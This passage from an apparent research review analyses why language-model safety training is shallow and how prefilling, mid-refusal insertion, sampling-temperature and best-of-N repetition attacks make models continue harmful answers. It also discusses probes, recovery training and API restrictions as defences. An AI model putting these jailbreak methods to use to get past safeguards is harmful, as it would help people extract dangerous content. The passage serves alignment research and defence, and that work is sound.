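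Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call their measurement evidence for a "soft" version of the assumption. They argue that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, where the same thought can take many forms. This is reasonable up to a point, since a model that splits its probability between "request" and "question" halfway through a refusal is still firmly refusing. But supervised fine-tuning rewards the exact token in the example, so the later part of a refusal does produce a training signal, though it mostly teaches the model which wording to prefer. The measurement therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem, that training does change later predictions but in ways that have little to do with safety.

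The limit on how far the weights move is also a strong assumption. Lyu and colleagues impose it by capping the learning rate, and the cap is lower when training takes more steps. They don't estimate C, B or the size of the gradient for a real model, so it's unclear whether real safety training stays within the limit. They prove the theorem only for SFT and DPO, whereas Meta used RLHF on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the source of much of the evidence for shallow alignment.

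### The incomplete-learning account

In the AAAI 2026 version of *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also blame weak gradients at later tokens, but they think the gradients are weak because of the tokens' position. They give two reasons. First, later tokens depend on a longer context, which they say dilutes the gradient as it passes through the model. Second, an early token influences every prediction after it, so the computation behind it receives gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term.

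Both reasons seem to imply that pre-training would also concentrate on the first tokens, since it uses the same kind of loss on texts that are often thousands of tokens long. But base models still learn to predict late tokens well, and Lyu and colleagues found that they do better at later positions than at the first few. The claim about dilution is also doubtful for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, because during training the error at the 50th token passes back through the same number of layers as the error at the first.

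Bach and colleagues give a formula for the strength of the gradient at each position, but their experiments compare the outputs of finished models. In the most striking experiment, they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a prefilling attack that supplies the first four tokens of an answer. They ran the base model alongside the aligned one and, at each step, lowered the aligned model's scores for the tokens that the base model favoured more, in proportion to the difference between the two models. This cut the attack's success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on nine standard tests of ability and toxicity changed by a point or less, but the score on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, fell from 53.3 to 48.6.

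This method exaggerates the difference that training made between the aligned model's predictions and the base model's. If the two models' predictions for later tokens had been identical, the attack would have worked as before. The result therefore suggests that safety training did affect the later tokens of this model, but too weakly to stop a harmful answer. It doesn't show why the effect was weak, because exaggerating a weak difference should help regardless of why it is weak.

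The exaggeration was also very large, raising the KL divergence from the base model to about 10 at the early positions and 6 at the late ones, compared with 1.8 and 0.5 without the method. A change of that size could turn some harmful answers into nonsense, which counts as safe, and tests that are mostly multiple choice might not reveal the problem. Bach and colleagues also built a training method on the same idea. It weakened prefilling attacks in all four models they tried, though by very different amounts.

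### Training only where harm is undecided

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyses the RLHF training objective, which minimises the expected harm of the model's answers, multiplied by a weight λ, plus the KL divergence from the base model. The paper tracks how the expected harm of the finished answer changes as the model writes each token. It rises after a token such as "Sure" and falls after "I cannot", but the average change is zero, so the expected harm is a martingale.

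Young proves that the training signal at each position equals the covariance between this expected harm and the effect of the weights on the token's log-probability. A position therefore gets a signal only to the extent that a different token there would change the answer's expected harm. The signal is exactly zero beyond the "harm horizon", Young's term for the point after which no token can change the harm.

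In the invented example, we can calculate how much total harm falls when training shifts the log-odds of each choice, log(p/(1 − p)), towards safety by the same small amount.

| Stage of training | P(start) | P(continue) | Effect of pushing on the start | Effect of pushing on the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.169 | 0.068 |
| After the model has learned to refuse | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0089 | 0.0009 |

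At first, the continuation of a response gets about 40% as much training signal as the start. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, the continuation gets only about 10% as much, and both signals are tiny. These figures illustrate Qi and colleagues' informal argument about RLHF.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues had already proved, in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, that the expected gradient for a request vanishes when all the answers a model gives to it earn nearly the same reward, even if that reward is far from the best possible. Young extends this kind of reasoning to each position in an answer.

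Young goes further and concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal result of standard training objectives, which can't produce deep alignment "regardless of optimization quality". I don't think that follows unless the harm is decided at the opening. In the example it isn't, because a base model that starts harmfully still turns back 10% of the time. The objective has a well-known exact solution, which multiplies the base model's probability for each complete answer by e^(−λ × harm) and rescales the results to sum to one. The base model refuses from the start with probability 0.25, starts harmfully and turns back with probability 0.075, and gives a full harmful answer with probability 0.675. If only the full answer counts as harm, with a score of 1, then setting λ to 5.4 reduces total harm to 0.9%, the same as in the shallow model. But the resulting model is deeply aligned, because it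 starts harmfully 24% of the time and continues in only 4% of those cases.

A real reward model would probably penalise the harmful opening too, which would make clean refusals more common. Still, the example suggests that RLHF produces shallow models because the training signal fades before the model learns to refuse after a harmful opening, rather than because the objective favours shallowness. In practice, the opening also doesn't fully determine whether an answer is harmful, since base models sometimes gave harmful answers even when Qi and colleagues started those answers with a refusal.

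Young also shows that the final KL divergence at each position should be small wherever the choice of token has little effect on expected harm. But the proof requires a small λ and treats each position as if it had its own weights. In a real model the positions share weights, so a later prediction can change even if there is no training signal at its position. Lyu and colleagues' argument that confident predictions are hard to change would explain why later predictions change little despite the shared weights, if base models were confident enough.

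Experiments with DPO also count against the idea that standard objectives can't affect later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of 200 rejected answers, up to position 128. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with a version that trains in stages. Ordinary DPO therefore had some effect well beyond the opening, and training in stages strengthened it. These results don't refute Young's theorem about the gradient, because the theorem concerns answers that the model writes itself, while DPO supplies the harmful answer.

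### Is shallowness the cause or a symptom?

On all three accounts, ordinary safety training does too little to change what a model does after a harmful opening, and each account leads to a remedy that adds training signal there. The accounts differ on which tokens go undertrained. For example, if a refusal ends by recommending a particular helpline, the helpline's name should get a strong training signal on Lyu and colleagues' account, because the base model couldn't have predicted it. The signal should be weak on Bach and colleagues' account, because the name comes late, and close to zero on Young's, because the answer is already harmless. Measuring the gradient at each token during safety training would help tell these accounts apart.

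Young's account also implies that if the decision about harm moves to a later position, the effect of training should move with it. *ShallowDefend* offers some support, since the effect of its training peaks near the token where the model decides how to respond. Overwriting that decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change, so much of the harm depends on that token. But training had also strengthened the reply itself, which wouldn't happen if the training signal stopped completely at the harm horizon.

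Autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue whatever course its text has taken, predicts that harmful text can redirect the model at any point, even after a long refusal. Shallowness alone does not predict this. Lyu and colleagues' attack, which inserts a harmful passage in the middle of a refusal, supports the prediction. Training a model to recover from harmful openings helps against this attack, but less than it helps against prefilling.

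The tendency is strong in a newer model, Qwen-3-8B, which dates from 2025 and can reason in writing before it answers. When Bach and colleagues used prefilling on it with 384 harmful requests, it gave harmful answers to 369. The model explicitly considered whether the request was safe in 145 of its answers, but 136 of those were still harmful, typically because it considered safety only after writing harmful content.

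A model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began comes from pre-training, and the model needs it to write coherently. Developers can't simply remove it, but they can train the model to make an exception when its own answer has turned harmful. Shallow alignment means they haven't trained this exception thoroughly enough. Shallowness is one cause of the attacks' success, because a model with the same tendency and better training would resist them more often. But the tendency is a deeper cause, and how far into an answer safety training reaches only partly measures how well the model has learned the exception.

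## Prefilling attacks

If a model has learned to stop a harmful answer that is already under way, it should do so when someone else has written the beginning. A prefilling attack tests this directly. The attacker fixes the first k tokens of the answer, and the model writes the rest with its usual weights, the original request and ordinary sampling settings. The first k factors drop out of the formula for the probability of an answer, which leaves:

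P(rest | x, y₁, … yₖ) = P(yₖ₊₁ | x, y₁, … yₖ) × P(yₖ₊₂ | x, y₁, … yₖ₊₁) × …

If safety training had changed only the probabilities of the prefilled tokens, which drop out in this attack, the aligned model would continue the response as it would have without that training. None of the other three attacks isolates P(continue) in this way.

The prefilled text takes the place where a refusal would go, and an agreeable opening also establishes what kind of answer the model is continuing. This is probably why a greeting worked much less well in Wei and colleagues' related attack. A longer harmful opening gives the model more to build on.

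### The curve for Llama-2-7B-Chat

Qi and colleagues reused the 330 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers from their KL divergence measurements. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat each request with the first k tokens of its harmful answer, let the model continue, and had GPT-4 judge the result. The table also shows the model's rate without an attack and the average gain from each additional token.

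| Harmful tokens fixed | Attack success rate | Gain per additional token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – |
| 5 | 42.1% | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 51.5% | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 56.1% | 0.5 points |
| 40 | 57.0% | 0.05 points |

Prefilling five tokens produced nearly three quarters of the effect of prefilling forty. The difference between 20 and 40 tokens is smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.5 points at 20 tokens. The shallow alignment account predicts this pattern, because if refusal depends on the first few tokens, getting past them should have a large effect and adding more harmful text should have little.

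### Why it levels off at 57%

With 40 harmful tokens prefilled, the attack still failed on 43% of the 330 requests. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, where a model always completes a harmful answer after its first token, the attack would succeed on every request.

Part of the gap probably has nothing to do with safety, since a vague or muddled answer counts as a failed attack. Even the base model, with no safety training and no prefilled tokens, gave harmful answers to only 68.6% of the requests. Compared with that figure, 57% suggests that safety training has almost completely failed. The comparison is rough, though, because the base model might also give more harmful answers if it started from the same 40 tokens.

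Safety training may also account for some of the gap. If a model had a 0.2% chance of abandoning a harmful 300-token answer at each token, it would complete the answer about 57% of the time after 20 prefilled tokens and 59% after 40, so its curve would also look almost flat. The levelling off therefore doesn't prove that safety training has no effect beyond the opening, since a weak effect spread over the whole answer could also produce it. Such an effect would fit Bach and colleagues' finding that a newer Llama model still diverged somewhat from its base model at later tokens.

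The system prompt may also have affected the results. Qi and colleagues indicate that they ran their safety tests with Llama-2's official system prompt, a standing instruction that stresses safety. This instruction influences every token the model generates, so it may have stopped some harmful answers that training alone would not have.

Lyu and colleagues got much higher success rates on HEx-PHI. They first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on plain refusals and ordinary instructions, and then found that prefilling succeeded on 75.3% of requests with 25 harmful tokens and 84.3% with 100. Ordinary instruction data can erode refusals, so the extra training may have weakened the model, and these figures don't correct the original ones. But they suggest that whatever kept the original success rate from rising above 57% was not very robust. The augmented model in the original study stayed below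 5% at all four prefill lengths, so a high plateau is avoidable.

### Longer openings and newer models

*Any-Depth Alignment*, an October 2025 paper from ByteDance and three American universities, extended the test to openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Well-aligned models rarely write harmful text that long, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to stop refusing and used its answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They prefilled the tested model's response with the first part of each answer, let the model continue, and searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases. They tested nine open-weight models, ranging from Llama-2 to OpenAI's gpt-oss, and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API.

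On AdvBench, prefilling 25 harmful tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%, even for gpt-oss, which was then two months old. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens and 0% to 15% of the time after the longest prefills.

Training on safety recovery examples increased refusals after a harmful prefill, though it helped less as the prefill grew longer. With a 500-token harmful prefill, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the requests in any of the four test sets, while a version trained to recover refused between 47% and 61%. The training examples placed the refusal somewhere in the first hundred tokens, so the effect extended well beyond the positions covered in training. The paper nevertheless describes an arms race in which attackers can use a longer prefill than the developer trained for.

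These refusal rates can't be converted into attack success rates, because a model counts as not having refused even if it drifts into vague, harmless text without apologising or refuses at the 60th token. Treating every non-refusal as harmful would overstate the attack's success, whereas Qi and colleagues' measure understates it by counting muddled answers as safe. Still, the newer models clearly had a similar problem, since they seldom stopped soon after they began continuing a harmful answer.

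### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model might continue a harmful answer because its internal state doesn't distinguish harmful text from harmless text, or because it does but the distinction doesn't affect what the model writes. The first problem requires teaching the model to recognise harm, while the second requires only strengthening the connection between recognising harm and refusing.

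*Any-Depth Alignment* provides considerable evidence for a failure to act. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally at each token) whether the answer so far is harmful. They used about 30,000 conversations, cut each answer to 500 tokens and sampled the hidden states every 25 tokens. The probe worked best when they temporarily inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn and read the hidden states there.

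Its accuracy on held-out examples was above 99.5%. It also detected nearly all the harmful answers in the prefilling test at every length up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length of the longest text it had trained on. With Gemma-2-9B, it wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of the answers in each of eight harmless test sets.

The probe also worked on answers that the tested models wrote themselves. This matters because the harmful training texts and the harmful openings in the test came from a jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless texts came from elsewhere, so the probe could have learned to recognise a writer instead of harm. On Gemma-2-9B, four kinds of jailbreak prompt succeeded on an average of 76.5% of AdvBench requests without a defence and 2% with the probe. The probe also let through almost all of Gemma's answers to the harmless test sets, so it could separate harmful from harmless text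 by the same writer.

A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain certain information, but not that the model can use it. To test whether it could, the team inserted the turn markers partway through an answer and let the model write up to 20 more tokens, with no classifier involved. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused between 79% and 94% of the requests, up from at most 1.3%. When the team asked the model directly whether its previous response was harmful, refusal rates were 95% to 99%.

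The marker experiment is also good evidence for the early-token account. Safety training taught the model to refuse in its opening tokens. Inserting the markers gives it a new set of opening tokens, and it refuses even though the harmful text is still in its context. An opening is wherever the model's turn begins, so the markers can create one 500 tokens into an answer.

*Any-Depth Alignment* goes further and claims that aligned models "inherently know" when their continuation is harmful, but its other results support a weaker claim. Hidden states at the last ordinary token of an answer were a much poorer guide to harm than those at the inserted markers. In one example with Gemma-2, internal features linked to refusal were nearly inactive throughout a harmful passage and became active only at the markers. The model may therefore assess its answer mainly when something prompts it to. If so,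 part of the problem is that it often doesn't check. The Gemma-2 example is only suggestive, because it examines the chat version with tools built for the base version.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to interpret. The team had no access to its hidden states and couldn't insert the markers directly, so they added an extra assistant message containing only the word "assistant". Claude's refusal rate rose to 90% or more. But Anthropic now states in its API documentation that it combines consecutive assistant messages into a single turn. If it already did so in 2025, Claude received no new turn markers, only a stray word after the harmful text. The interruption alone may have made it refuse.

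Fine-tuning shows even more clearly that a model's hidden states can distinguish harmful text from harmless text without the model refusing. Training Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2 on harmful answers removed much of their tendency to refuse, but the probe still caught about 90% of Gemma's prefilled answers and nearly all of Llama-2's. Token position can't show whether a refusal direction explains this, because that depends on the model's internals.

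### Harmful text after a refusal

An ordinary prefilling attack puts harmful text at the start of the model's response. Lyu and colleagues put it later. They cut off a refusal at a random point, added the start of a harmful answer and let the model continue, so the response still opened with the tokens that safety training is meant to produce.

The refusal gave almost no protection. Against the further-trained version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded on 77% to 86% of the requests, depending on the length of the harmful passage. When passages of the same length came at the start, it succeeded on 75% to 84%.

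This result refutes the early-token account only if the account claims that a safe opening makes the rest of an answer safe. Qi and colleagues found that aligned models gave no harmful answers after a refusal opening, but in their test nobody interrupted the refusal. If the account claims instead that safety training mainly changes predictions at the opening, the result is to be expected. If training left the later predictions much as they were in the base model, the aligned model should continue harmful text at the 200th token about as readily as the base model would.

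The result therefore extends the explanation to any position where an answer can turn harmful, as autoregressive consistency predicts. Lyu and colleagues write that "depth" is "not the full primitive".

Their training experiments show why the wider version matters. They trained one copy of the model to recover from harmful openings and another to recover from harmful passages inserted at random points in a refusal. The table gives the range of attack success rates for harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

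| Further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harm at the start | Harm after part of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from inserted passages | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training on inserted passages protected the model against prefilling almost as well as training on harmful openings did, but training on harmful openings didn't protect it nearly as well against inserted passages. Depth could explain part of the difference, because a passage inserted at a random point in a long refusal can fall well beyond the 50 tokens of harmful text used in training. But the models trained on harmful openings may also have learned to recognise answers that are harmful from the first word, instead of learning to stop whenever their text turns harmful.

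The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, although prefilling attacks succeeded more often against the Gemma model trained on inserted passages (14% to 29%) than against the one trained on harmful openings (7% to 23%).

An attacker who can insert text in the middle of an answer can also write its beginning. Against a model without recovery training, the attacker gains almost nothing by putting a refusal before the harmful text. Adding the refusal helps mainly when a developer has trained the model only against harmful openings.

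### Where a reasoning model's answer begins

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their output has two beginnings, the first tokens of the reasoning and the first tokens of the visible answer. The model may already have written thousands of tokens by the time the visible answer begins, and those tokens may include the decision to comply or refuse. A visible answer that starts with "I cannot" might then only repeat a decision made much earlier.

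*ShallowDefend* offers the best evidence of where the refusal decision occurs. In its model, which was trained to assess requests before responding, the token that states the decision has much of the effect that "I cannot" has in Llama-2-7B-Chat, even though it begins neither the assessment nor the response.

Bach and colleagues' test of Qwen-3-8B showed that the ability to reason doesn't protect a model if the harmful text comes before the reasoning. *Any-Depth Alignment* includes two more reasoning models, gpt-oss and a small Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. For gpt-oss, the team inserted the markers that open the final answer, not those that open the reasoning, so they read the model's hidden states at the start of the final answer. The probe caught nearly all harmful answers from both models. Inserting the markers without the probe worked less well on the small Qwen model,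 which often continued the harmful answer anyway. Its hidden states distinguished harmful text very reliably, but that distinction had much less influence on what it wrote.

The refusal rates for these two models may be too low, because a search of the next 50 tokens could miss a refusal that comes after longer reasoning. The same problem may affect the test in which the team asked models to judge their own answers. That test failed on reasoning models, and the paper attributes the failure to their need to write at length before giving a good response.

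For a reasoning model, it makes more sense to define the opening as the point where the model commits to complying or refusing. This keeps the central idea of the account but makes it harder to test. If researchers can place that point anywhere, they can claim that any successful attack got past it. They need to locate the point before they attack the model, for example by changing one part of the reasoning at a time and measuring how much the final answer changes.

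### Restrictions on prefilling

Anthropic has gradually taken control of both openings away from its customers. In 2025, when it still recommended prefilling, it did not allow it together with extended thinking, its name for written reasoning. It has since removed prefilling from its newer models. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from a company that makes software for building AI agents, states that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. Of the 4.5 models, which still do, Anthropic plans to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, but it gives no date for Claude Haiku 4.5.

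The one exception is that when a Claude model refuses partway through an answer, the customer can sometimes send the unfinished text to another Claude model to continue. Anthropic issues a token that permits this single prefill and rejects the request if the text differs from what the first model wrote, so the customer can't substitute a harmful opening of their own. But the second model still starts from text that led to a refusal, and a shallowly aligned model would be most likely to continue in that kind of situation.

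Anthropic also protects the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers can't turn off that model's reasoning. Anthropic returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which customers send back with the rest of the conversation. For accounts created since August 31, 2026, the API by default returns an error if the customer has changed anything before such a block. Customers can choose to drop the affected blocks instead, and the model continues without that reasoning.

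Customers can still write earlier assistant messages, because they send the API the whole conversation. An attacker could invent a harmful answer, present it as the model's own and ask for more in a new user message. But the model would then begin a new turn, which is when the experiments with turn markers suggest it is most likely to refuse.

Blocking prefilling doesn't make the model more robust. An attacker can still try to make it write a harmful opening by adding a suffix or asking it to start with a particular phrase. Anthropic also runs separate safety classifiers on Opus 5.5, including one for biology and one for cybersecurity, which can stop an answer even when the model doesn't refuse.

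Developers of open-weight models can't impose such restrictions. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, point out that these models allow prefilling by design and have to rely mainly on safeguards inside the model. The defences in *Any-Depth Alignment* wouldn't solve this problem, since anyone with their own copy of a model can switch off the probe or leave out the inserted markers.

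The restriction also makes the newest Claude models harder to study. *Any-Depth Alignment* could measure Claude Sonnet 4's response to harmful openings only because Anthropic's API allowed prefilling. Outside researchers can't repeat the test through the ordinary API on models that reject it. If other attacks on these models fail, it will be hard to tell whether the models have learned to stop harmful answers or the classifiers have blocked them.

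## Attacks through sampling settings

In a sampling attack, the attacker generates answers under different sampling settings until the model happens to write a harmful opening, which the attacker would supply directly in a prefilling attack.

### How the settings weaken a refusal

*SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct begins its answers to harmful requests with the token "I" with a probability of about 0.95. Suppose the remaining probability is split between "To" (0.03), "The" (0.01) and a thousand other tokens that share the last 0.01 equally. "To" and "The" are realistic alternatives because *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) lists them as the most common openings when the related Llama-3.1-8B doesn't refuse.

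| Settings | "I" | "To" | "The" | The other thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 95% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Temperature 2 | 22% | 4% | 2% | 72% |
| Temperature 2, top-k of 3 | 78% | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.95 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability. At a temperature of 2, "I" is still the most likely single token, but the thousand unlikely tokens are together more likely than "I", and most of them would start a nonsensical answer. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found this problem with Llama-3.1-8B in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. Even with its default top-p of 0.9, the model wrote garbled text in 70.5% of its answers at a temperature of 1.5 and in nearly all of them at 2.

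Top-k removes the unlikely tokens, so the attacker gets readable text while a refusal still becomes less likely. In the example, the chance of opening with "To" or "The" rises from 4% to 22%. A strict top-p instead guarantees that the response opens with a refusal.

Qi and colleagues think the attack works because a shallowly aligned model is protected mainly by opening with a refusal, and an answer that happens to start with "To" has already avoided that opening.

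### The 2023 attack and its replication

Huang, Gupta and colleagues introduced the attack in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). They collected answers to each harmful request from open-weight chat models of the time, using 49 combinations of settings. They then used a scoring model to pick the worst answer and a classifier trained on human preferences to judge it. They found that this made aligned models give harmful answers far more often, without a special prompt or any change to the weights.

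Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It succeeded on 54.9% of the requests in HEx-PHI and 84.3% of those in MaliciousInstruct, the set Huang's team had used.

Besides varying the sampling settings, the original attack makes two changes. It draws 49 responses instead of one, so there are more chances for a harmful one, and it leaves out the system prompt, which in Llama-2's case stresses safety.

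### What repetition alone can do

Suppose every answer to every request has the same chance p of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N answers is harmful is then:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The shallow model in the earlier two-factor example had a p of 0.9%. With 49 answers per request, it would give at least one harmful answer to 1 − 0.991⁴⁹, or about 36%, of the requests. By the same formula, the reported 54.9% corresponds to a p of about 1.6%, and the reported 84.3% to about 3.7%.

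Repetition could explain the whole result if single answers were harmful often enough before the attack. Qi and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B-Chat produced no harmful answers in their main test, but 1.5% of its answers were harmful before fine-tuning in their fine-tuning experiments, presumably because the prompts were different. At a rate of 1.5%, drawing 49 answers would produce at least one harmful answer 52% of the time, close to the success rate they reported. If the true rate was nearer zero, the changed settings or the missing system prompt must have raised it.

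Sampling more answers per request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge scores all 49 answers to each request and wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones as harmful, about 39% of requests will have at least one false success.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat each of 50 AdvBench requests 100 times, with unchanged wording and at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one answer per request, none of their three judging methods found a success. With 100 answers per request, a search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, the classifier from Huang's team gave 80%, and a newer model following a stricter scoring guide gave 50%. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

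Even the lowest of these figures is high for a model that seemed perfectly safe when asked once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled far more heavily, drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests at a temperature of 1 and without a jailbreak. The table compares the share of requests that got a harmful answer when the model always chose the most likely token with the share that got at least one in 10,000 tries.

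| Model | Most likely answer | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The same judge scored all the answers, so its errors could inflate the figures in the right-hand column. But the models differ greatly, and for more than four fifths of the requests, the judge considered none of Olmo-3-7B's answers harmful.

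These results show that locking the sampling settings, as Anthropic has done on some models, offers limited protection, because a customer can still ask the same question again.

### Why the risks aren't equal

For one request at fixed settings, separate answers are independent because the software makes a fresh random draw each time. The independence assumption fails when researchers pool different requests. Ten refusals in a row suggest that the model reliably refuses that request, so an eleventh becomes more likely. The risk also varies across the 49 combinations of settings, and at a very low temperature the answers are nearly identical.

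For the same average risk, repeated sampling breaks fewer requests when the risk varies between them. If a tenth of the requests had a 16% risk per answer and the others had none, the average would still be 1.6%, but 49 answers would break only 10% of the requests instead of 55%. The 1.6% calculated from the replication is therefore the lowest average risk that could have produced its result, and the 52% calculated from the other baseline is an upper limit. This makes it more likely that the settings or the system prompt contributed.

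Measurements by Howard and colleagues show the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. The model refuses some harmful requests when it always picks the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, it gave a coherent answer that wasn't a refusal in 4.3% of its attempts at these requests. If every request had been equally likely to draw such an answer, about 36% of them would have drawn one within ten attempts. The actual figure, for a slightly larger set of requests, was 17%.

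Small changes in wording can also greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times and estimated the risk for each version. To measure very small risks, they steered the tested model towards harmful answers, sampled answers from this altered version, and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated risk from about one in seven million to about one in 700.

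Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a separate risk for each request, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If α and β are the two parameters of that distribution, the success rate after many attempts is approximately:

1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

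Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls as a power of N. This is much slower than the exponential fall that would occur if every request had the same chance of being broken on each attempt. If α is 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng's team predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by 12 points.

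They studied attacks that can also vary the prompt between attempts, so their results aren't specific to sampling settings. But for any attack that can be repeated, rankings of models or attacks based on single answers may not hold. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

### What changing the settings adds

Researchers have to hold the number of answers fixed to isolate the effect of temperature. Howard and colleagues sampled ten answers per request at each of three temperatures from seven open-weight models, including several from 2026. Among requests that a model refuses when it always takes the most likely token, they measured the share that got at least one coherent non-refusal. Between temperatures of 1 and 2, this share rose from 3.2% to 15.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 6.8% to 14.5% for Gemma-4-12B and from 16.9%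 to 38.2% for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. It also rose for the other four models.

Temperature therefore has its own effect, but much of the risk was already present at a temperature of 1. The study also measured refusals instead of harm, and some of the refused requests were harmless, so a non-refusal wasn't always a safety failure.

Top-k and top-p seem to matter less than temperature. *SafeChain* (2025) found that a safety score for a small reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 series fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while top-k and top-p made no significant difference. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that all three settings had some effect and that temperature again had the strongest. On one of its test sets, attacks succeeded much more often once the temperature passed 0.8,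 even though the models had extra safety training.

Isolating the effect of removing the system prompt would require another comparison, with and without the prompt, using the same sampling settings and number of answers. Otherwise, that effect is attributed to the sampling settings.

### Where a harmful answer departs from a refusal

Repeated sampling exposes any risk that remains in a model, whether its alignment is shallow or deep. A model that starts a harmful answer 18% of the time but continues it in only 5% of those cases has the same 0.9% risk per answer as the earlier shallow model, so the attack would succeed equally often against both. The attack's success therefore doesn't show that the opening tokens are the cause. After Qi and colleagues deepened the model's alignment, the attack's success rate on HEx-PHI fell to 11.3%. This is better evidence, but the extra training may also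 have made harmful openings rarer.

A more direct test would locate the point where a harmful answer departs from a refusal. Researchers could cut a successful harmful answer after each token, have the model write many continuations from each cut, and plot how often these are harmful. A steep rise within the first five tokens would support the early-token account, while a gradual rise over a hundred tokens would count against it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies this method to written reasoning, cutting after each sentence and generating ten continuations from each cut.

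*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that, across repeated answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, one or two first tokens, such as "I", began the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers. This would be expected if refusals and compliant answers to the same request differ from the first token. But the figures pool many requests, so the same pattern could also arise if the models almost always refused some requests and almost always answered others. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing different answers to the same request.

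Howard and colleagues took 91 harmful requests for which Qwen2.5-7B's most likely answer opens with a refusal, nearly always "I'm sorry, but I", and sampled eight answers to each at a temperature of 2. In 57% of these answers, the first four tokens were the same as in the most likely answer. Another 19% opened with a different recognised refusal, and 24% did not match any known refusal opening.

However, the model rarely complied even when it didn't begin with its usual opening. In a larger set of harmful requests at the same temperature, about 47% of its answers opened with a stock refusal, another 45% refused in other words, and only 6% were coherent non-refusals. An unusual first token is therefore not enough to produce a harmful answer. In the earlier example, "The" could also begin a sentence explaining that the activity is illegal. This result is compatible with the early-token account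 if the opening matters because it commits the model to complying or refusing, but it is evidence against a version in which safety depends on a few stock phrases.

Researchers could settle the matter more cleanly by always taking the most likely token for the first five positions and sampling the rest at the attacker's settings, then doing the reverse. If harmful answers nearly disappeared in the first case and survived in the second, the sampling of the first five tokens would be responsible. Howard and colleagues' defence resembles the first half of this test. It checks whether the most likely answer starts as a refusal and, if so, returns that answer. At a temperature of 2 without the defence, between 14.5% and 38.2% of refused requests, depending on the model, drew a coherent non-refusal in ten attempts. The defence cut this to between 1.5% and 11.9%. But it replaces the whole answer,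 so the result can't show how much of the improvement comes from the first few tokens.

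## Adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix makes a harmful opening likely on the first try, whereas a sampling attack relies on one coming up by chance.

### What the search aims for

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the GCG search. They choose an affirmative opening y* that agrees to the request x and restates it, then look for the suffix s that minimises

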